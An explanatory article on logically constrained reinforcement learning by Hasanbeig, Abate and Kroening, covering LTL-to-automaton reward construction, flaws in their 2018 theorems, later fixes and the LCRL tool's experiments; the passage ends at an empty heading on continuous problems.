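# Logically constrained and cautious reinforcement learning: the work of Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening at Oxford

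## How does a logical formula become a reward for a learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A person normally writes the reward, which is a rule that gives a number for each thing the agent does. In logically constrained reinforcement learning (LCRL), the user instead states the goal as a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time, and a program works out the reward from the formula.

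Mohammadhosein Hasanbeig developed the method as a doctoral student at the University of Oxford, advised by Alessandro Abate and Daniel Kroening. Abate leads the computer science department's Oxford Control and Verification group, which works on proving properties of systems whose behaviour is partly random. The three first set out the method in a 2018 preprint, *Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. "Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints", which they presented in 2020 at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents, deals with safety during training. Hasanbeig's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (2020), combined the two lines of work. A paper on the LCRL software followed in 2022. The fullest version of the theory is in a 2023 journal article by Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate, *Certified Reinforcement Learning with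 Logic Guidance*.

### The learning problem

The method models the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability $P(s,a,s')$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. That probability depends only on the current state and action. Each state also has labels for the facts that are true there, such as "this is region A".

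Much of this literature uses the same small example. In *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*, Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014) put an agent on a five-by-five grid. The agent must visit regions A and B again and again, and must never enter region C. Its movements are unreliable. The action "upper right" moves it right with probability 0.4 and up with probability 0.4, and otherwise leaves it in place.

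A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. To compare policies, reinforcement learning usually adds up the rewards that each one can expect, after shrinking the later ones:

$$U(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{n=0}^{\infty} \gamma^n R(s_n,a_n)\right]$$

Here $R$ is the reward and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that keeps the infinite sum finite. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 0.35.

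Q-learning is a standard way to find the best policy when nobody knows $P$. The agent keeps a table with one number $Q(s,a)$ for each action in each state, its current estimate of the discounted reward to come. After taking action $a$ in state $s$ and landing in $s'$, it corrects one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \mu\left[R(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

The bracket is the difference between the old estimate and a new one, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The learning rate $\mu$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of this gap the agent closes. If the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate decreases at a suitable rate, the table converges to the true values, and the best policy is to take the action with the highest entry in each state. The rule does not use the probabilities $P$, which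 makes this learning model-free. A model-based learner first estimates $P$ and then plans with the estimate.

### Why hand-made rewards go wrong

Suppose a designer wants the behaviour in the grid example and gives the agent a reward of 1 for every step it spends in A or B. Suppose also that the agent moves reliably, that A and B are four steps apart, and that $\gamma = 0.9$. Counted from its first arrival, the agent's total discounted reward is $1 + 0.9^4 + 0.9^8 + \dots$, or about 2.9, if it moves back and forth between the two regions, but 10 if it stays in A. Rewarding only arrivals does not fix this, because the agent can still get about 5.3 by repeatedly stepping out of A and back in.

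But the right reward at A depends on whether the agent has been to B since its last visit, and the agent can't tell that from its position alone. Tasks with an order (fetch the key, then open the door) have the same problem. The designer must also pick a penalty for entering C, and if it is too small, the agent gets more total reward by entering C than by avoiding it. In the 2023 article, Hasanbeig and colleagues describe this as tedious parameter tuning that can leave the agent brittle and its policy hard to interpret.

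Even a well-placed reward can rank policies wrongly, because a sum of rewards measures how often good things happen. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, compare a policy that is certain to make progress on the task every ten steps with one that makes progress at every step but has a 50% chance of failing altogether. The first is better for a task that must go on for ever, but the second has a higher average reward per step (0.5 versus 0.1).

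### Stating the task in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for statements about infinite sequences of events. Its simplest formulas are labels, which are true or false of the first state in the sequence. The ordinary connectives "and" ($\wedge$) and "not" ($\neg$) combine them, and two further operators bring in time:

- "Next $\varphi$" holds if $\varphi$ is true of the sequence that starts one step later.
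- "$\varphi_1$ until $\varphi_2$" holds if $\varphi_2$ becomes true at some step and $\varphi_1$ is true at every step before it.

The two operators that people use most are shorthand. "Eventually $\varphi$", written $\Diamond\varphi$, means "true until $\varphi$". "Always $\varphi$", written $\Box\varphi$, means that "not $\varphi$" never happens. Nesting them gives order and repetition. $\Diamond(p \wedge \Diamond t)$ is true if the agent reaches $p$ and reaches $t$ at that point or later. $\Diamond\Box t$ is true if it gets to $t$ at some point and stays. $\Box\Diamond A$ is true if, at every moment, there is still a visit to A ahead, which amounts to infinitely many visits. The grid task is then

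$$\Box\Diamond A \wedge \Box\Diamond B \wedge \Box\neg C$$

Because the environment is random, a policy satisfies a formula with some probability, and the aim is to maximize this satisfaction probability. On the grid of Sadigh and colleagues, no policy succeeds on every conceivable run, because the agent's moves might keep failing forever. The probability of that is zero, so some policies have a satisfaction probability of 1.

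### From the formula to an automaton

A formula about infinite sequences gives the agent no signal to act on at any single step. The method therefore translates the formula into an automaton, a finite-state machine that reads the labels one step at a time and changes state in response. The state records the agent's progress on the task.

The authors chose a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton (LDBA), which they build with a translation that Salomon Sickert and colleagues published in 2016. The automaton has an initial part and a final part. Once a run enters the final part, it cannot leave, and each label there leads from a given state to exactly one next state. The final part contains all the accepting sets $F_1, \dots, F_f$, which are sets of states. The automaton accepts a run if the run visits every accepting set infinitely often.

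The two parts are connected by transitions that the automaton can take without reading a label, and these represent guesses about the future. For example, with the formula "eventually always $a$, or eventually always $b$", no finite history can show whether the agent has entered $a$ for good. The automaton can stay in its initial part or jump at any time, either to a state where only $a$ may follow or to one where only $b$ may follow. If a different label appears after the jump, the guess was wrong and the run fails. In LCRL the agent makes the guess. Each jump becomes an extra action that changes the automaton's state but leaves the agent where it is, and Q-learning estimates its value as it would for any other action, such as moving left.

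Sadigh and colleagues had used a deterministic Rabin automaton, whose transitions involve no guessing. Its acceptance condition is a list of pairs $(G_i, B_i)$, and it accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits $G_i$ infinitely often and $B_i$ only finitely often. They gave a positive reward in $G_i$ and a negative reward in $B_i$ (500 and −500 in the grid example, with a discount factor of 0.98). Each pair needs its own reward and round of learning, and the user then checks which of the resulting policies satisfies the formula.

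Rewards based on Rabin pairs can fail when there are two or more pairs. Hahn and colleagues give an example with four cells, in which the agent must settle in either of two good cells and avoid a bad one. One move takes it to a good cell at random, and if it stays there, it is certain to satisfy the formula. But each Rabin pair rewards only one of the good cells, so an agent that lands in the other has an incentive to leave, at the risk of hitting the bad cell. When the random moves are fifty-fifty, each of the two learned policies satisfies the formula with a probability of only two thirds. An LDBA does not split the reward between pairs.

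The other reason for choosing the LDBA was its size. A Q-learning agent has to learn a value for every combination of environment state and automaton state, so a larger automaton slows learning. In the worst case, the size of a deterministic Rabin automaton is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Hasanbeig and colleagues point out in the 2023 article that the LDBA is only singly exponential for formulas with no "until" inside an "always", though its worst case for LTL as a whole is also doubly exponential. On the grid task, they counted three states in the LDBA and six in the Rabin automaton, which gave 75 and 150 combined states, and they reported faster learning with the LDBA. This comparison slightly favors the LDBA, because the grid formula needs no guesses and a deterministic Rabin automaton with four states would also work.

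### Running the two side by side

Combining the MDP with the automaton gives the product MDP, whose states are pairs $(s,q)$ of the agent's position $s$ and the automaton's state $q$. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, the automaton reads the labels of $s'$ and moves from $q$ to $q'$. The probability of the joint move is $P(s,a,s')$, since the automaton adds no randomness. In the product, "in A, with B still to visit" and "in A, with B just visited" are different states, so a policy can treat them differently without remembering earlier states.

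The agent doesn't need the product to be built in advance. It starts with the automaton in its initial state and uses the labels it observes after each step to update $q$. It keeps track of one automaton state and needs neither a map nor transition probabilities. "Model-free" here means that the agent starts without knowing what its actions do. It still needs an outside source of correct labels, for example to tell it when it is in region A.

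### The accepting frontier

What remains is to decide where to pay. A fixed reward for every accepting state would bring back the parked agent, which could sit in one accepting set and collect for ever. The authors' answer is to keep a list of the accepting sets still to be visited in the current round, the accepting frontier $\mathbb{A}$, and to pay only for those. At the start the frontier contains all the accepting sets. After a step that takes the automaton to $q'$, the reward is

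$$R = \begin{cases} r_p & \text{if } q' \in \mathbb{A} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $r_p$ is any positive number. Then the frontier changes. In the preprint Hasanbeig and colleagues define the update as

$$\mathbb{A} \leftarrow \begin{cases} \mathbb{A} \setminus F_j & \text{if } q' \in F_j \text{ and } \mathbb{A} \neq F_j \\ (F_1 \cup \dots \cup F_f) \setminus F_j & \text{if } q' \in F_j \text{ and } \mathbb{A} = F_j \\ \mathbb{A} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

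When the agent visits a set on the list, that set is crossed off. If it was the only one left, a new round starts with every set except that one.

For the grid task, picture an automaton that enters a state $q_A$ when it reads A and stays there until it reads B, which takes it to $q_B$. Reading A again takes it back. The accepting sets are $\{q_A\}$ and $\{q_B\}$. Reading C sends it to a dead end. A walk then goes like this:

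| The agent enters | Automaton state | Reward | Frontier afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| an unlabelled cell | start | 0 | $q_A$, $q_B$ |
| A | $q_A$ | $r_p$ | $q_B$ |
| an unlabelled cell | $q_A$ | 0 | $q_B$ |
| A again | $q_A$ | 0 | $q_B$ |
| B | $q_B$ | $r_p$ | $q_A$ (new round) |
| B again | $q_B$ | 0 | $q_A$ |
| A | $q_A$ | $r_p$ | $q_B$ |
| C | dead end | 0 | episode over |

The second visit to A earns nothing because A has already left the frontier. The visit to B completes the round, and since the new round leaves B out, the agent has to return to A for its next reward. With the same numbers as before and $r_p = 1$, moving back and forth between A and B is still worth about 2.9, but staying in A is now worth 1, because the agent is rewarded only on arrival. Entering C carries no penalty, but C is a dead end with no accepting set, so the agent loses all the rewards it would have earned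 later. After the first reward in this example, the automaton's state also determines which region gives the next one, so the agent's table has all the information it needs.

Read literally, the 2018 rule fails for a formula with only one accepting set, such as $\Box\Diamond A$. The first visit to that set empties the frontier, nothing refills it, and the agent never receives another reward. In the 2023 article, Hasanbeig and colleagues add a condition that leaves the frontier unchanged in this case, so the agent keeps receiving rewards for visiting the set.

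The reward still doesn't match the formula exactly, because a discounted sum favours quick visits to $A$, whereas $\Box\Diamond A$ is just as true if the visits come a thousand steps apart. The proof that maximising the reward also maximises the satisfaction probability therefore needs a discount factor close enough to 1. In *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026) drop discounting for some tasks of this kind and maximise the average reward per step instead. They report that this works better than competing methods based on discounting in tasks that run on without resets.

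### Who was first?

Hasanbeig and colleagues open their preprint of 24 January 2018 by presenting "the first model-free Reinforcement Learning (RL) algorithm" for goals of this type. In a preprint dated 3 October 2018, Hahn and colleagues, at the universities of Liverpool and Colorado, offered "the first solution for model-free reinforcement learning" of omega-regular objectives, a class of goals that includes everything LTL can express. They also used limit-deterministic Büchi automata but did not cite the Oxford preprint. The claim remained in the conference version about six months later, *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2019).

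Hahn and colleagues credit the work of Sadigh and colleagues as the first attempt at the model-free problem, though a flawed one, whereas Hasanbeig calls it purely model-based in the thesis. The algorithm supports Hasanbeig's description, because it counts how often each action leads to each state, turns the counts into estimated probabilities and uses those in every update. But the theorem behind it covers any algorithm that maximises the discounted reward, so a reader in 2014 could have replaced the algorithm with Q-learning. Sadigh and colleagues had the idea of deriving a reward from an automaton's acceptance condition and giving it to a standard learner more than three years before the Oxford preprint.

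The Oxford preprint is also only partly model-free. Alongside Q-learning, it has an optional routine that calculates the probability of satisfying the formula. The routine estimates transition probabilities from counts, much as Sadigh and colleagues did, but Q-learning does not need it to learn the policy.

The Oxford group's method came about eight months before that of Hahn and colleagues, so by date it has the better claim to be the first model-free method for full LTL. But "first solution" is a stronger claim than "first algorithm", and whether Hahn and colleagues were entitled to make it depends on whether the policy that maximizes the Oxford reward is the right one.

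## Does maximising this reward make the formula as likely as possible to hold?

With the 2018 preprint's discounting, which uses the same factor in every state, maximising the reward does not always make the formula as likely as possible to hold. Hahn and colleagues published a small counterexample, and the Oxford group's 2023 article changes the discounting in a way that deals with it. The corrected theorem holds for finite MDPs under some conditions, but Q-learning can still fail to find the policy it describes.

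### The theorems of 2018

In the preprint, Hasanbeig and colleagues state that if any policy satisfies the formula, the policy with the highest discounted reward does too (Theorem 2). By their definition, a policy satisfies a formula if its probability of success is above zero, even if it succeeds only once in a thousand runs. They also state that the policy with the highest discounted reward maximises the probability of satisfying the formula (Theorem 3).

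The proof of Theorem 2 uses the fact that, under a fixed policy, every run in a finite product MDP eventually enters a recurrent class, a set of states that the agent never leaves and in which it keeps returning to every state. If the class includes a state from every accepting set, the agent keeps completing rounds and earns rewards forever. Otherwise, it reaches a round it can't complete, and the rewards stop. With a discount factor close enough to 1, endless rewards are worth more than a finite number of them, so a policy that never satisfies the formula can't be optimal.

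The environment determines how close $\gamma$ must be to 1. Suppose one policy succeeds with probability 0.01 and then earns a reward of 1 at every step, while another earns a single reward of 1 and then gets stuck. Their expected returns are $0.01/(1-\gamma)$ and 1, so maximising the reward favours the first policy only if $\gamma$ is above 0.99. The preprint's experiments used $\gamma = 0.9$.

For Theorem 3, Hasanbeig and colleagues start from the standard method for a known MDP, which finds the regions of the product MDP where the agent can stay for ever and keep visiting every accepting set. The highest possible satisfaction probability is the highest probability of reaching such a region, so a single reward of 1 on arrival gives the right policy. They then argue that, "given any discount factor", the LCRL reward is worth a constant $c$ times this single reward, and that maximising one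 therefore maximises the other. But $c$ is not constant, because it depends on how long the agent takes to reach the region and how often it earns rewards once inside.

### A counterexample

Hahn and colleagues built their example around that last dependence, and wrote that it affects both the LDBA approach and the older Rabin automata approach. The agent chooses between a safe action, after which it is certain to satisfy the formula, and a risky one. The risky action may ruin the task, but if it succeeds, the agent makes progress twice as often as after the safe action.

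Their example has only one accepting set, and a version with two regions avoids the trouble that the 2018 frontier rule has with that case. Suppose the agent has to visit A and B again and again and never enter C. Action $a$ leads to a place where A and B are two steps apart. Action $b$ leads with probability 0.6 to a place where they are next to each other, and with probability 0.4 into C. The agent earns a reward of 1 each time it arrives at the region it visited less recently. Counted from the first possible arrival, the two choices are worth

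$$U_a = 1 + \gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma^2}, \qquad U_b = \frac{0.6}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ this gives about 5.3 for $a$ and 6.0 for $b$. An agent that maximises the reward takes the risky action $b$ and fails in 40% of runs, although it could have succeeded in all of them.

A discount factor closer to 1 does not help. At 0.99, the values are about 50 and 60. If the risky action succeeds with probability $p$, it has the higher value whenever $p > 1/(1+\gamma)$, and this threshold falls towards one half as $\gamma$ approaches 1. A factor of 0.5 gives the right answer for $p = 0.6$ but the wrong one for $p = 0.7$. Theorem 3 is therefore false for every constant discount factor. The example does not contradict Theorem 2, but only because a 60% chance of success counts as satisfying the formula.

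Xuan and Wang (2024), in *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward*, also describe the constant-discount approach as flawed, though they cite a 2019 paper that the Oxford group wrote with other researchers. This supports Hahn and colleagues' claim to have the "first solution", which was defensible because the Oxford preprint's central theorem was wrong.

### Ending the episode at random

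In Hahn and colleagues' own method, each accepting transition of the automaton ends the episode with a small probability $1-\zeta$, and the agent receives an undiscounted reward of 1 when this happens. A run with infinitely many accepting transitions therefore earns the reward with probability 1, however far apart those transitions are. In the example, $a$ is now worth 1 and $b$ is worth 0.6, which are the true satisfaction probabilities.

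Some error remains, because a run can make progress for a while and then fail. A run that makes $k$ accepting transitions before failing still collects the reward with probability $1-\zeta^k$, which is almost 10% for $\zeta = 0.99$ and $k = 10$. Hahn and colleagues prove that the best policy for this reward is also the best for the formula if $(1-\zeta)f < \delta$. Here $f$ is the largest expected number of accepting transitions that any policy makes before it settles into a recurrent class, and $\delta$ is the gap in satisfaction probability between the best policies and the next best.

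A user who doesn't know the environment knows neither number. In one of their tests, a long chain of accepting transitions led to a dead end, and the learned estimate of success on that route reached its true value of zero only at $\zeta = 0.9999$. At that setting the agent receives a reward for only one in 10,000 accepting transitions, so learning can be slow.

### Discounting only when a reward arrives

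In the 2023 article, Hasanbeig and colleagues let the discount factor depend on the state:

$$\gamma(s) = \begin{cases} \eta & \text{if the agent earns a positive reward} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\eta$ is a constant between 0 and 1. A reward now loses value for each earlier reward, not for each earlier step. A run that earns rewards for ever is worth $r_p/(1-\eta)$, however far apart they are. A run that earns $k$ rewards and then fails is worth $r_p(1-\eta^k)/(1-\eta)$. With $\eta = 0.9$ and $r_p = 1$, action $a$ is worth 10 and action $b$ is worth 6, so the agent makes the right choice.

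For any policy $\pi$ and formula $\varphi$, the expected reward is

$$U^\pi = \frac{r_p}{1-\eta}\left[\Pr(\varphi) + \sum_{\text{failing runs } \rho} \Pr(\rho)\left(1-\eta^{k(\rho)}\right)\right]$$

where $k(\rho)$ is the number of rewards that the agent earns on run $\rho$. The sum is the error, and it vanishes as $\eta$ approaches 1. It has the same form as the error in Hahn and colleagues' method, because multiplying all later rewards by $\eta$ has the same effect on the expected total as stopping with probability $1-\eta$. So $\eta$ has to be close to 1 for the same reason as $\zeta$, and the user is equally unable to calculate how close.

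The idea predates 2023. In *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives*, Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues trace it to a 2020 paper by Alper Kamil Bozkurt and others, which uses one discount factor for accepting states and another for the rest. Hasanbeig and colleagues cite that paper as an alternative because its reward depends on the discount factor and theirs does not. This difference only changes the scale of the values.

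The article's main theorem is that, for some discount factor close enough to 1, a policy that maximises the expected reward on the product MDP also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. The theorem needs more conditions than its wording suggests. The article introduces the state-dependent discount as "a possible tuning strategy", but the proof depends on it, and the example above shows that the theorem is false with a constant discount.

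The theorem also covers MDPs with continuous states, but its proof divides the states into transient ones and a finite number of recurrent classes, which is only guaranteed to be possible when the MDP is finite. A finite MDP also has finitely many deterministic policies, so one value of $\eta$ can be close enough to 1 to rank the best of them correctly. With infinitely many policies, the gap between the best and the rest can be arbitrarily small, so there may be no such value. For learning with neural networks, Hasanbeig and colleagues say that guarantees of reaching an optimal policy "are not well developed".

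Q-learning also needs the reward to depend only on the current product state and action, but the accepting frontier is not part of that state. Hasanbeig and colleagues therefore claim in Proposition 1 that the automaton's current state always determines the frontier. This is true of the grid automaton described earlier once the first reward has been given, but not of every automaton that fits their definition.

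In one example, a corridor has A at the left end, B at the right end and an unlabelled cell between them. The task is $\Box\Diamond A \wedge \Box\Diamond B$, and the automaton has three states: "just read A", "just read B" and "just read neither". It accepts the correct runs. But when the agent is in the middle cell, the automaton is in the same state whether the agent came from A, with the next reward to the right, or from B, with the next reward to the left. A policy that picks one fixed action there will keep visiting only one of the regions. The proof of Proposition 1 assumes that the repeated goals have an order because some are parts of others, but "visit A again and again" is not part of "visit B again and again". Adding the frontier to the agent's state solves the problem, but with $f$ accepting sets it can multiply the number of states by up to $2^f$.

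### When waiting costs nothing

Since the discount factor is 1 between rewards, the agent loses nothing by waiting. Suppose it can either go to a region where it will succeed or stay where it is. Both actions have the same value because the agent can still go at the next step, so an agent that always breaks the tie in favour of staying never succeeds. Hasanbeig and colleagues define the optimal policy as one that chooses at random among tied actions, so that the agent eventually leaves. This works if the values are exact, but estimates learned from random samples are rarely equal.

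Xuan and colleagues found a related problem in the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a state equal to the reward there plus the discounted expected value of the next state. Q-learning is a way of solving this equation from experience. The equation has exactly one solution if the discount factor is below 1 everywhere, but may have many if it is 1 in some states.

Their example has three states. From $s_1$, action $\alpha$ leads to $s_2$, which is accepting, and action $\beta$ leads to $s_3$, which is not. The agent then stays where it is for ever. They write $\gamma_B$ for the discount factor in accepting states and set the reward there to $1-\gamma_B$, so that endless success is worth 1. The equations for the two final states are

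$$V(s_2) = 1-\gamma_B + \gamma_B V(s_2), \qquad V(s_3) = V(s_3)$$

The first equation gives $V(s_2) = 1$, but every number solves the second. The true value of $s_3$ is 0, because the agent earns nothing there. A learner that settles on $V(s_3) = 2$ will prefer $\beta$ and always fail. Xuan and colleagues name the 2023 Oxford article among the works that allow this. They prove that, for a fixed policy, the solution is unique and correct if the value is set to zero in every recurrent class with no accepting state.

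In Q-learning, the table's starting values can lead to the wrong solution. The update for $s_3$ replaces the entry with itself, so the entry never changes. Suppose the agent uses the Oxford reward with $r_p = 1$ and $\eta = 0.9$, and every entry starts at 12. The entry for $s_2$ falls to its true value of 10 and the entry for $s_3$ stays at 12, so the agent chooses the trap. The 2023 article allows any finite starting values.

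Starting at zero solves this example, and Xuan and Wang proved something more general. If the policy is fixed and the transition probabilities are known, repeated Bellman updates from zero converge to the true values. The updates may not reduce the largest error at every step, but they do so over a block of $n'+1$ steps, at least by the factor

$$1-(1-\gamma_B)\,\varepsilon^{n'}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the smallest non-zero transition probability, and $n'$ is the number of non-accepting states from which the agent might still reach an accepting state or move to another class. The guarantee can be very weak. With $\gamma_B = 0.99$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $n' = 10$, each block of 11 steps is guaranteed to remove only one part in a trillion of the error.

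Xuan and Wang leave open what happens when the policy changes during learning, as it does in value iteration (Bellman updates that always use the best action) and in Q-learning. Value iteration converges to the true optimum if it starts from zero. After $k$ rounds of updates, it gives the highest expected reward the agent can collect in $k$ steps. No reward is negative, so this number never falls as $k$ grows, and its limit is the highest expected reward the agent can collect with no step limit.

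Q-learning can still fail from a zero start, because it learns from random samples. Suppose "go" leads with probability 0.6 to endless success, which the agent has already learned is worth 10, and otherwise to a trap, so its true value is 6. With a learning rate of 0.5, two lucky attempts raise the entry for "go" to 7.5. If the agent then tries "stay" three times, the entry for "stay" rises to about 6.6, because each update moves it towards the best entry in the same state. Further attempts at "go", with a decreasing learning rate, bring its entry back to about 6. But "stay" now has the best entry, so updating it uses its own value as the target and never lowers it. The agent then prefers to stay for ever, and the formula fails.

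A discount factor slightly below 1 between rewards removes this trap, because the entry for "stay" shrinks a little with each update. It also gives the Bellman equation a single solution and restores the usual convergence proof for Q-learning. The drawback is a small preference for quick success. With a factor of 0.9999, a delay of 100 steps reduces the value by about 1%. Bozkurt's version with two discount factors allows this setting, whereas the formula in the 2023 article fixes the factor between rewards at exactly 1.

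### Average rewards and finite experience

Another way to avoid choosing a discount factor is to maximise the average reward per step. A simple average has the same flaw as the constant discount. In the example above, it favours the risky action, which earns 0.6 per step, over the safe one, which earns 0.5. Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) solve this in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation to Average Rewards*. They use a reward machine, a finite automaton that sets the reward based on the history of the run. They prove that a policy with the highest average reward then also has the highest probability of satisfying the formula, and that an agent can find such a policy in the limit by solving a series of discounted problems.

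All these guarantees apply only after unlimited experience. A user would rather know how many training steps make the policy nearly optimal with, say, 95% confidence. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2022), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that no algorithm can give such a number in advance for an unrestricted environment, unless a fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether the formula holds. No fixed number is always enough for "eventually reach A" or "always avoid C", so no algorithm can give this guarantee for either formula.

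The reason is that very rare events can decide the outcome. Suppose one action never leads into C and another does with probability one in 100 million each time the agent takes it. An agent that repeats the second action for ever will enter C with probability 1, so it satisfies "always avoid C" with probability 0. But in a million trials there is a 99% chance that the agent never enters C, in which case the two actions look the same. For any number of trials, there is an environment with equally few states in which the danger is too rare to show up. Ordinary discounted reward doesn't have this difficulty, because events in the distant future hardly affect the total.

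A guarantee therefore needs extra information about the environment. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2024), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, use a quantity they call the ε-recurrence time, which measures how long a policy takes to approach its long-run behaviour on the task. Their algorithm is model-based, and the number of samples it needs is polynomial in this time and the other parameters of the problem. In the example with the rare danger, the recurrence time is very long, and an agent that has seen only the first million steps cannot discover this.

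## What does the LCRL software do, and what do its tests show?

LCRL is a Python package that trains an agent on a task given as an automaton. Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate (2022) describe the tool in *LCRL* and run it on 27 test problems. LCRL estimates the probability of satisfying the task, and in 17 of the 20 problems with an exact answer available, its estimate is within 0.05 of that answer. But the estimate comes without a proof, and a separate routine that the group proposed for calculating the probability can give the wrong answer however much data it has.

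### Using the tool

The user supplies two Python objects, the environment and the LDBA. The environment needs three functions: one to restart it, one to carry out an action and return the new state, and one to return the labels of a state, such as "safe" or "room1".

LCRL users must translate the formula into an automaton themselves, and the instructions on the package's PyPI download page recommend a separate program, OWL, for this. The user then writes the automaton's transitions in Python and lists its accepting sets. In 2022 Hasanbeig and colleagues planned to connect LCRL to OWL directly "in the short term". The page for release 0.0.9.2 cites a 2024 paper, so someone was still updating the package then, but it describes the same manual steps.

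Mistakes are easy to make at this stage, and the tool paper's own example contains one. The task is to reach one of two goals and stay there, and the automaton has one jump for each goal. The jumps must be called `epsilon_1` and `epsilon_2` for the code to work, but the accompanying text gives their names as `epsilon_0` and `epsilon_1`. An agent trained with these settings could never commit to the second goal, and the user would get no warning. The theorems about LCRL take the automaton as given, so they don't rule out this kind of mistake.

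The tool offers three learning algorithms. Q-learning, the default, is for finite problems. Neural fitted Q-iteration handles continuous states, such as a position on a map, with a finite choice of actions. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) also handles continuous actions, such as how hard to push. After training, LCRL saves the learned model, tests the policy in simulation, and saves the results and some plots.

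None of these files contains a proof, but the PyPI page describes the policies as "certified to satisfy the given LTL property with maximum probability". In the thesis, Hasanbeig uses "certificate" to mean the probability of satisfying the property. The project's web page, *Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning (LCRL)*, also describes the policies as certified. According to the page, LCRL calculates this probability during learning if the state space is finite.

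### The first experiments

In the 2018 preprint, Hasanbeig and colleagues tested the method on two grids of 40 by 40 cells and one of 3 by 3. A robot could move in four directions or stay where it was. Each action worked as intended with probability 0.85, and otherwise took the robot to a random nearby cell, possibly the one it was already in. In the hardest task, it had to visit one region, then reach a target and stay there, without entering an unsafe region.

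They show the paths the robot took on the large grids after 200 episodes and 400,000 steps, but give no success rates. On one of the grids, the path length settled only after almost 400 episodes.

In the harder Pacman test, the agent had to eat two pieces of food in either order while avoiding ghosts, which chased it with probability 0.9 and otherwise moved at random. After about 20,000 episodes, LCRL had found a stable winning policy that took about 25 steps on average. A human player needed 23, but faced ghosts that moved predictably. Ordinary Q-learning, with a reward for winning, won only occasionally and never found a stable policy.

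This comparison shows the value of memory more than the value of the new reward. Hasanbeig and colleagues explain in the 2023 article that both learners received a reward only for completing the task. But ordinary Q-learning did not have the automaton's state, so it had no record of whether the agent had already eaten one of the pieces of food. A programmer could have added that fact to the state by hand, and testing ordinary Q-learning this way would have shown whether LCRL has any further advantage in Pacman.

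The third experiment used the five-by-five grid of Sadigh and colleagues. LCRL produced the same paths after 50 iterations as their algorithm did after 600, with a product MDP half the size. The preprint's abstract presents this as an improvement of "one order of magnitude" over existing approaches, but the evidence is one task on one grid. The two methods also differed in their rewards and in whether they estimated transition probabilities, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from the smaller automaton.

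### A wider set of tests

The 2023 article gives a better comparison, because Hasanbeig and colleagues ran LCRL with both kinds of automaton on many tasks. The table shows some of their results, averaged over ten training runs. PRISM is a model checker, a program that calculates the exact probability from a complete description of the environment.

| Task | Environment states | LCRL's estimate | PRISM | Episodes with LDBA | Episodes with Rabin automaton |
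|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid of Sadigh and colleagues | 25 | 0.994 | 1 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Slippery grid, four regions in order | 1,600 | 0.980 | 1 | 6,000 | 15,000 |
| Frozen lake 3, one target | 1,600 | 0.969 | 0.972 | 5,000 | 9,400 |
| Frozen lake 4, four regions in order | 120 | 0.846 | 0.973 | 2,000 | 9,000 |
| Frozen lake 5, four regions in order | 400 | 0.735 | 0.972 | 7,000 | timed out |
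| Frozen lake 6, four regions in order | 1,600 | 0.947 | 0.947 | 5,000 | timed out |
| Pacman, small | 729,000 | 0.290 | timed out | 80,000 | 400,000 |
| Pacman, large | 4,251,000 | 0.282 | timed out | 180,000 | timed out |

On the grid of Sadigh and colleagues, the LDBA needed half as many episodes as the Rabin automaton, a much smaller gain than the twelvefold one of 2018. Across the tasks that both finished, the Rabin automaton needed 1.7 to 5 times as many episodes, and it timed out on five others. These results support the choice of the LDBA, but not a general claim of a tenfold gain.

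Most of the estimates are close to PRISM's, but the one for frozen lake 5 is too low by almost a quarter. Hasanbeig and colleagues give it as 0.735 ± 0.235 and call the second number a standard error. If the ten estimates lie between 0 and 1, that can't be right, because their standard error could be at most about 0.15. In many rows the two numbers add up to exactly 1, so the second may be the distance from the average to the best run.

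The learning rate may explain some of the error. The proof that Q-learning converges assumes a rate that decreases over time, but the settings for every finite task list a rate of 0.9. If the rate stays at 0.9, each update replaces nine tenths of the old estimate with the latest sample, so in a slippery environment the estimate keeps jumping.

The accuracy of an estimate doesn't show how good the policy is. In the tool paper, Hasanbeig and colleagues tested the policies directly on one task, frozen lake 1, where the agent has to reach a target and the best possible success rate is 99.83%. They tried 25 combinations of the learning rate and the discount $\eta$, with ten training runs for each combination and 100 test runs of each policy. The average success rate was 95.7%, with a range of 88.9% to 99.5% across combinations.

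They conclude that LCRL is robust to these settings. For $\eta$, however, this task is an easy test, because an agent that fails to reach the target has earned no rewards, so the error discussed in the previous section is zero for every value of $\eta$. A task in which the agent can earn several rewards and then fail would have been more informative.

The Pacman results also differ from those in the preprint, which reports a stable winning policy. On the larger versions of the game tested here, LCRL's estimated chance of winning is under 30%. PRISM could not handle either version, so it is unclear whether a much better policy exists.

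### Continuous problems and neural networks

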